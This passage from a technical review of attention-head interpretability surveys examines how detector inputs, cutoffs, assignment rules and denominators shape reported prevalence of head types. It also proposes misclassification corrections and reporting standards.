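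In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) removed each of the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of Aya-23 8B, a multilingual model, one at a time. The model answered 500 questions in English and the same questions in Hindi, and another model marked the answers right or wrong. Naufil calls the heads whose removal had no visible effect in either language "miscellaneous heads", and suggests that they may serve a language that the study did not test, respond to text that the questions did not include, or act as backups. Some removals may also have changed the model's confidence without changing whether its answers were right.

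Backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head, which makes it hard to show that the head is inactive. Other heads can hide the effect too. When McDougall and colleagues removed three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, later heads compensated for part of the loss. Head 10.7 and another suppressing head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they no longer had a strong prediction to suppress. To show that a head is inactive, a researcher should therefore check both that its output is small and that the model performs well without it.

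Heads with several roles are especially at risk of weak average scores. By one estimate, they make up at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose a head like the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token within years and split words, and these make up 2% of the text. They would add only 0.018 to its previous-token score. Scoring the head only at those positions would reveal the behaviour.

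A survey could label every head, reaching 100% coverage, and still miss a behaviour that many heads produce together. Luger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which each of many heads has a clear role when it attends strongly, but their weaker attention, taken together, performs a different function.

These reasons can overlap. A head with several roles may have one that no detector tests for and another that scores below the cutoff. None of the surveys in the table sorts its unclassified heads by reason, so the relative importance of each reason is unknown.

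### Two heads without a good description

Two middle-layer heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 pass a detailed test but still lack an adequate description. One is the answer-selection head. Another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, explains such heads using multiple-choice questions. The model marks the correct option with a "correct answer" feature. When the model is about to answer, the head attends to that option and carries its information forward.

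If researchers built a survey detector from this account, it would probably detect the answer-selection head. But when Luger and colleagues examined the text where this head was most active, none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question.

Luger and colleagues think the head's general role may be to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They have a handful of examples that fit a loose template, but no description precise enough to check for failures on every example in their dataset.

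The difficulty may come from how many separate matches the head makes. Before the softmax, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is, leaving aside scaling and some details of newer models, a sum of products:

$$s_{i,j} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} (u_r \cdot x_i)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each pair of directions $u_r$ and $v_r$ links a property of the current position to a property of an earlier one. The number of terms, $d$, is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. If one term dominates, a short rule such as "attend from a closing bracket to an opening one" may be enough to describe where the head attends.

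Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head needs many terms, even if they all serve one purpose. They suggest that most attention behaviours might need only two to six terms, a range that researchers have interpreted before. Others may need nearly all the available terms, and dividing such a head into simpler parts could break up a single behaviour.

The other head attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. It attends from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. To test whether the head favours the odd one out, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in one country when one of them was foreign. Of the five cities, the foreign one received the most attention from the country's name in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

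The head's weights help explain this result. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the running total from which the head reads, the vectors for countries and their own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. Once the head has turned countries into queries and cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and close to zero for cities in other countries. The weights therefore reverse the similarity and steer attention away from a country's own cities. Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression.

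On ordinary text, the rule fits less well. Some of the head's strongest examples do not involve places, while others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 0.87 of its attention in this head on a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at that position, a connection that the word "a" alone does not reveal.

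Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. The median across 51 other African countries was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87. The difference between countries therefore explains only part of the head's response to "Ivory Coast".

A detector built from the 185 city sentences would give this head an almost perfect score. Coverage would rise by one head, although Luger and colleagues consider same-set suppression only part of what the head does with places. Measuring the share of the head's effect that this rule explains, as in the study of head 10.7, would show how much remains unexplained.

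### Surveys without a fixed list

Clustering groups similar heads or attention patterns before anyone names them. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) already took this approach, with diagonal, vertical and dense patterns, where "dense" means that a head spreads its attention fairly evenly.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, clustered attention patterns from three StarCoder2 models, which write code. They treated each pattern as an image and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of it. They grouped similar patterns using the vision model's internal summary of each image. For every head, they clustered about 110,000 patterns from ten kinds of Java completion task and from random tokens.

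Many heads produced several clusters. Some patterns resembled known types, such as induction heads, but others contained squares that Katzy and colleagues had not seen documented before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so a survey that tests heads only on random tokens would miss them even if it had a detector for them.

Given the cluster that each head's pattern fell into, a separate program could also predict whether the model's completion was correct, with 55–70% accuracy depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%, because half the completions in the data were correct.

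However, the clusters do not give a count of head types. Katzy and colleagues clustered each head separately, so a cluster in one head has no established counterpart in another. Two similar square patterns ended up in different clusters because the vision model compares whole images, not the shapes within them. The researchers say their method finds patterns that deserve closer study but does not explain them.

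Other clustering methods leave no unclassified heads because they assign every head to a group. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clustered heads that help a protein model recognise repeated sequences. One standard criterion supported three clusters and another two. The researchers chose three because three clusters separated heads that attend to a fixed relative position from heads that favour particular amino acids, which made the clusters easier to interpret. The number of head types therefore depended partly on what the researchers found interpretable.

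A leftover class can also get a more positive name. *DeAR* (2026) generated short phrases to describe each head in a model that handles images and text, then clustered the phrases into 12 concepts, such as location, animal and emotion. It called heads "attribute heads" if their phrases centred on one concept, "generalization heads" if their phrases were widely scattered, and "mixed heads" if they fell in between. A survey with detectors for the 12 concepts might leave many mixed and generalization heads unlabelled. The names describe how varied a head's phrases are, but scattered phrases could come from a general function, several unrelated roles or poor descriptions.

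Cluster membership, like head scores, can change with the test data. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared clusters from two image collections. In one model, a cluster contained only heads from the last three layers on CIFAR-100, but heads from throughout the network on ImageNet-1K. Last-layer heads formed a distinct group in both collections, but the finer assignments differed.

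Comparing clusters with types defined in advance is a useful check. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) did this for 17 models. It looked for heads whose attention profiles correlated at 0.5 or higher with a template for repetition or one for novelty. It also clustered the profiles of each model's 20 top-ranked heads without using the templates. The two methods selected similar heads, with an average overlap of about 0.74 for each type, but the sets matched exactly in only 4 of the 17 models for either type. Because both methods used the same attention profiles, their agreement supports the grouping more than it supports any claim about what the heads do. The study also kept heads that matched neither template visible by putting them in a "neither" category.

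## Whether prevalence figures describe the model or the detectors

Published coverage figures run from 21% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from the way researchers designed their surveys. A sceptic could go further and argue that no prevalence figure, taken alone, describes a model. The argument has three premises:

1. To produce a prevalence figure, a survey needs a model, test inputs, a head score, a cutoff, an assignment rule and a denominator.
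2. With the model held fixed, changing any of the other five can change the figure greatly.
3. Nothing in the model favours one set of choices over another.

The first premise follows from what a survey is. There is an example for each part of the second:

| What changes | Where | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | LLaMA3-8B | First-token heads: 99% on natural text, 0% on one repeated token |
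| Score | Average of 14 models | Inactive heads: 4.6% by first-token attention, 12.2% by the best other score |
| Cutoff | Pythia 1B | Induction heads: 2% at 50 times baseline, 9% at 10 times |
| Assignment rule | 30 top-ranked heads of Pythia 410M | Induction heads: one if only the highest score counts, three if a selectivity of 50 is enough |
| Denominator | 124-million-parameter model | Labelled heads: 93% of the 30 heads tested, 19% of all 144 |

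The change of inputs is extreme, since nobody would normally survey a model on a single repeated token. Gu and colleagues found that the share of first-token heads hardly changed across 17 kinds of text from a standard training dataset.

### Comparing models with one procedure

To compare models, researchers can keep all five choices the same. Any difference in the results must then come from the models.

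Gu and colleagues trained several small models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero, and tested each one on 64-token texts with a cutoff of 0.3. Without weight decay, 15% of heads were first-token heads. The share was 41% at a weight decay of 0.5 and practically zero at 5.0, where the model also predicted text much worse. The detector was the same throughout, so these differences come from the models.

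The sceptic's conclusion therefore depends on the word "alone". The statement "41% of heads are first-token heads" is incomplete because it omits the cutoff and the text length. Adding them gives "41% of heads have a first-token score above 0.3 on 64-token texts", which does describe the model.

However, a comparison made with one procedure may not hold for another. Gu and colleagues also measured the share of first-token heads in these three models:

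| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |

Mistral-7B has the largest share of first-token heads on natural text, LLaMA2-7B on random tokens and GPT2-XL on a repeated token. GPT2-XL probably stands out on repeated tokens because it adds a different learned vector at each position, so the first token remains distinguishable from its copies. That is a real difference in how the models represent position, but it does not show that GPT2-XL has more first-token heads in general.

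The same cutoff can also be stricter in one layer or model than in another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B, an average value vector length of 1.0 could be the largest of any head in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Elhelo and Geva allowed for this kind of difference when they counted a head's top 25 tokens in Llama instead of its top 10. Using 10 everywhere would have made the test harder for Llama, which has a larger vocabulary. A fair comparison depends more on using cutoffs with the same meaning, such as a given false-alarm rate, than on using the same number.

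Similar percentages in different models can also be less informative than they look. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short passage in a long text and asked models about it. They scored each head by how often it attended to the token the model was copying into its answer. In models from four families, 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, which they summarise as about 5% in every model. But 45–73% of heads scored zero, so counting every head that scored above zero would give 27–55%. The highest share is about twice the lowest at either cutoff, but the shares look constant at 0.1 because the percentages are small.

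The 5% also covers only one kind of retrieval. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts strict copying and may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. *DySCO* (2026) describes an alternative method that ranks heads by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant document. The share of heads it selects, typically the top 1–2%, is set in advance, so it cannot show whether 5% was too low.

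### Is the share of specialised heads constant?

Xu's claim that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of different sizes rests on three models:

| Model | All heads | Heads tested | Heads labelled | Share of tested | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124-million-parameter model | 144 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 16.9% |

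In each model, Xu tested only the 20.8% of heads whose output varied most with the input over the course of training. The share of all heads that got a label therefore could not exceed 20.8%, and it would be about 17% if 82% of the tested heads got one. The share of tested heads that got a label fell from 93% to 81%.

Testing half as many heads would have produced a different constant percentage. The top 15 heads in each of the two smaller models and the top 40 in Pythia 410M make up 10.4% of each model's heads. Based on Xu's success rates at various ranks, 15, 14 and about 36 of these heads would have labels, or 9–10% of all heads in every model.

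The range of sizes is also narrower than the eightfold range Xu describes, since 410 million parameters is only 3.3 times 124 million. A range that wide would have to start from the 51-million-parameter model, which has no such count.

Xu justifies testing about this many heads by ranking them by how much their output varies. The curve bends after 30, 23 and 70 heads in the three models, or 16–21% of the total. This suggests that a similar share of heads in each model has highly variable output, but not that the remaining heads do nothing recognisable. Xu cites this constant share in recommending that future users of the method test about 18% of a model's heads. Anyone who follows this advice and divides the number of classified heads by the total number of heads cannot get a prevalence above about 18%.

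The same paper contains evidence that far more heads would pass. Xu states that at least 70% of the heads in Pythia 410M are first-token heads at the same cutoff of 30 times baseline. That is at least 269 heads, only 20 of which were among the 80 tested. Adding the 45 tested heads with other labels gives at least 314 of 384, or 82%. The 70% may be approximate, because Xu also applies it in one passage to all the models with a billion active parameters, and the figure for Pythia 1B is 54%. In the 124-million-parameter model, 20.1% of heads, or 29, are first-token heads, and none is in the top 30. Together with the 28 labelled heads, they bring coverage to at least 40%.

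If attending to the first token is not specialised work, first-token heads should not count among the tested heads either. Without them, the share falls as the models grow, from 19% to 15% to 12%.

Xu's main defence of the 17–19% range is that a separate method gives the same result. This method counts the heads whose induction selectivity exceeds a noise floor, measured from attention to random positions. The share is 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, and Xu considers this strong evidence that the range reflects the structure of these models.

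But the two methods count different things, so they could produce the same percentage while selecting almost entirely different heads. The noise-floor method tests only for induction, while the original labels were mostly for attention to the previous or current token. Of the heads tested, only two in Pythia 160M and one in Pythia 410M had an induction label. Xu does not report how many heads both methods select. In Pythia 160M, one method selects 27 heads and the other 26, and two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about five by chance.

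The match also disappears in other models. The noise-floor method gives 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu accepts that the constant share is not universal and limits the claim to models of the same family and scale. Pythia 1B falls outside the range, which leaves two models. Xu suggests that the share varies with how common first-token heads are. However, Pythia 410M, OLMo 1B and OLMoE all have at least 70% first-token heads by Xu's account, and their shares are 18.5%, 4.7% and 27.3%.

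The 17–19% figure is therefore mostly a result of how many heads Xu tested. The results still support the narrower finding that 81–93% of the heads with the most variable output match one of six simple attention patterns.

### Correcting a count for false labels

Even a good detector makes mistakes, and if a head type is rare, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, the apparent prevalence $p$, meaning the share that tests positive, is

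$$p = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose 3% of a model's 1,000 heads are of some type, and a detector for that type has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It labels 24 of the 30 true cases and, by mistake, about 29 of the other 970 heads. The survey then reports a prevalence of 5.3%, and more than half of the heads it counts are false positives.

The result is very sensitive to specificity, because almost all heads are non-cases:

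| Specificity | Reported prevalence | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 97% | 5.3% | 55% |
| 95% | 7.3% | 67% |

Two models with the same true prevalence could get quite different figures if the detector makes more mistakes in one of them. False labels can also hide real differences. At a specificity of 97%, true prevalences of 1% and 5% would appear as 3.8% and 6.9%, so a fivefold difference would look less than twofold.

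Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator after the researchers who proposed it in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Entering 5.3% for $p$ recovers the true 3%. If the detector had labelled only 2% of heads, the estimate would be −1.3%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever the reported share is below the false-positive rate. A negative estimate means that false labels alone could account for the whole count, or that the error rates are wrong.

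Testing every head in a model does not remove the need for the correction. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) makes this point for populations of a fixed size, where the count would include false positives even if every member were tested.

The correction also applies to the 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B for which GPT-4o described a pattern. In the sample that graduate students checked, GPT-4o found 95% of the patterns that people could see. The reported error rates imply a specificity of about 64%, so the corrected figure is

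$$\frac{0.62 + 0.64 - 1}{0.95 + 0.64 - 1} \approx 0.44$$

The corrected figure is slightly below the earlier estimate of 47%. The two differ because GPT-4o described a pattern for about 67% of the heads in the checked sample, compared with 62% overall. With only 272 checked heads, the corrected figure could plausibly be from about 36% to 52%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report this uncertainty. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs. It then varied the error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times to get a range for each corrected figure. The method assumes the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs. A survey of heads would need a similar assumption, which is risky when researchers measure error rates on one model and apply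 them to another.

The correction also needs a standard for which heads are true cases. This is harder to set than in antibody testing, where a patient either has antibodies or does not, because induction scores often form a continuum with no natural boundary. Researchers would have to choose a more demanding test as the standard, such as ablation or close inspection, and apply it to a random sample of heads. The sample would have to include unlabelled heads to show how many true cases the detector missed.

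### When the model favours one count

The sceptic's third premise, that nothing in the model favours one set of choices, is sometimes false. A gap in the scores can keep the count the same over a range of cutoffs, as with the four induction heads of OLMoE. Detectors built in different ways may select the same heads, the selection may stay the same when the data changes, and ablation may confirm that the heads do what their label describes. Each of these results would be unlikely if the count came only from arbitrary choices.

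Xu tested stability directly by taking the 124-million-parameter model, which had been trained on a collection of web pages called FineWeb, and continuing its training on another collection, OpenWebText. Before and after this further training, the same five heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50, and the share of first-token heads was 20.1%.

This was a mild test because both collections contain English web text, the second stage was short, and the model was already well trained. Xu acknowledges that training on code or other languages might have changed more. The test also kept the survey's test inputs the same, so it does not show whether those five heads would stand out on different ones.

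Wu and colleagues found similar stability after larger changes. They compared base models with versions that had been further trained on long texts, trained for chat, or converted to a mixture of experts. The retrieval scores of corresponding heads correlated at more than 0.8. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the hidden-passage test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

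Heads are less stable when a model is trained again from scratch. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times from different random starting points. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Similarity also fell sharply as the test prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Several heads could be matched to the same counterpart, so these figures may overstate how well the heads in two runs correspond.

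The share of heads with a given function can be stable across runs even when the individual heads differ. In the six runs of Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the method picked out four to six of the 128 heads each time for recalling a code word, but they were mostly different heads in different layers. A count that recurs in many runs describes the architecture and training method, even though each list of heads describes only one trained model.

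The evidence for four of the figures discussed so far is uneven:

| Figure | Same count across cutoffs | Independent detectors | Change of data | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four induction heads in OLMoE | Yes, from 30 to 50 times baseline | No test | No test | 7.5 times the effect of random heads on web text |
| Five induction heads in the 124-million-parameter model | No, three to six heads | No test | Same five heads after new training data | Clear effect for three of the five |
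| About 5% retrieval heads | No, 27–55% above zero | No test | Similar scores after further training | Much larger effect than random heads |
| 17–19% specialised heads | Depends on how many heads are tested | Similar share in two of five models, for a different behaviour | No test | Only a few heads |

The counts of induction and retrieval heads each have two kinds of support, so they probably reflect something real about the models, even if the exact numbers could change. The 17–19% figure has no convincing support.

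### What a survey should report

Most of the problems above would be easier to spot if surveys published more than a percentage. A useful report would include:

- the test text, its length, and whether it begins with a start-of-text marker;
- the exact formula for each score, including the baseline of any ratio;
- the number of heads tested as well as the number in the model;
- the rule for heads that pass several cutoffs, with counts for all labels as well as the highest-scoring one;
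- the count at several cutoffs, and preferably every head's score;
- a list of the labelled heads, so that others can check whether their detectors select the same ones;
- an estimate of false and missed labels, with its uncertainty;
- the results of ablation beside those for random heads and the intact model.

Publishing every head's score would help most, because readers could then apply their own cutoffs and assignment rules. It takes little extra work, since a survey computes the scores anyway. Repeating the survey on a second set of texts is also easy. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* comes close to this standard for its own question, repeating its comparisons at four cutoffs and one of its interventions at two other positions in the text. Ablation and human checks take more work, but doing them on a random sample of heads would be enough for a first estimate of the error rates.

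In Xu's result for the 124-million-parameter model, 28 of the 30 heads whose output varied most reached 30 times baseline for one of six attention targets on synthetic 256-token sequences. At least 29 of the other 114 heads reached the same cutoff for the first token. Including this information would make the result read quite differently from "19% of heads do specialised work".
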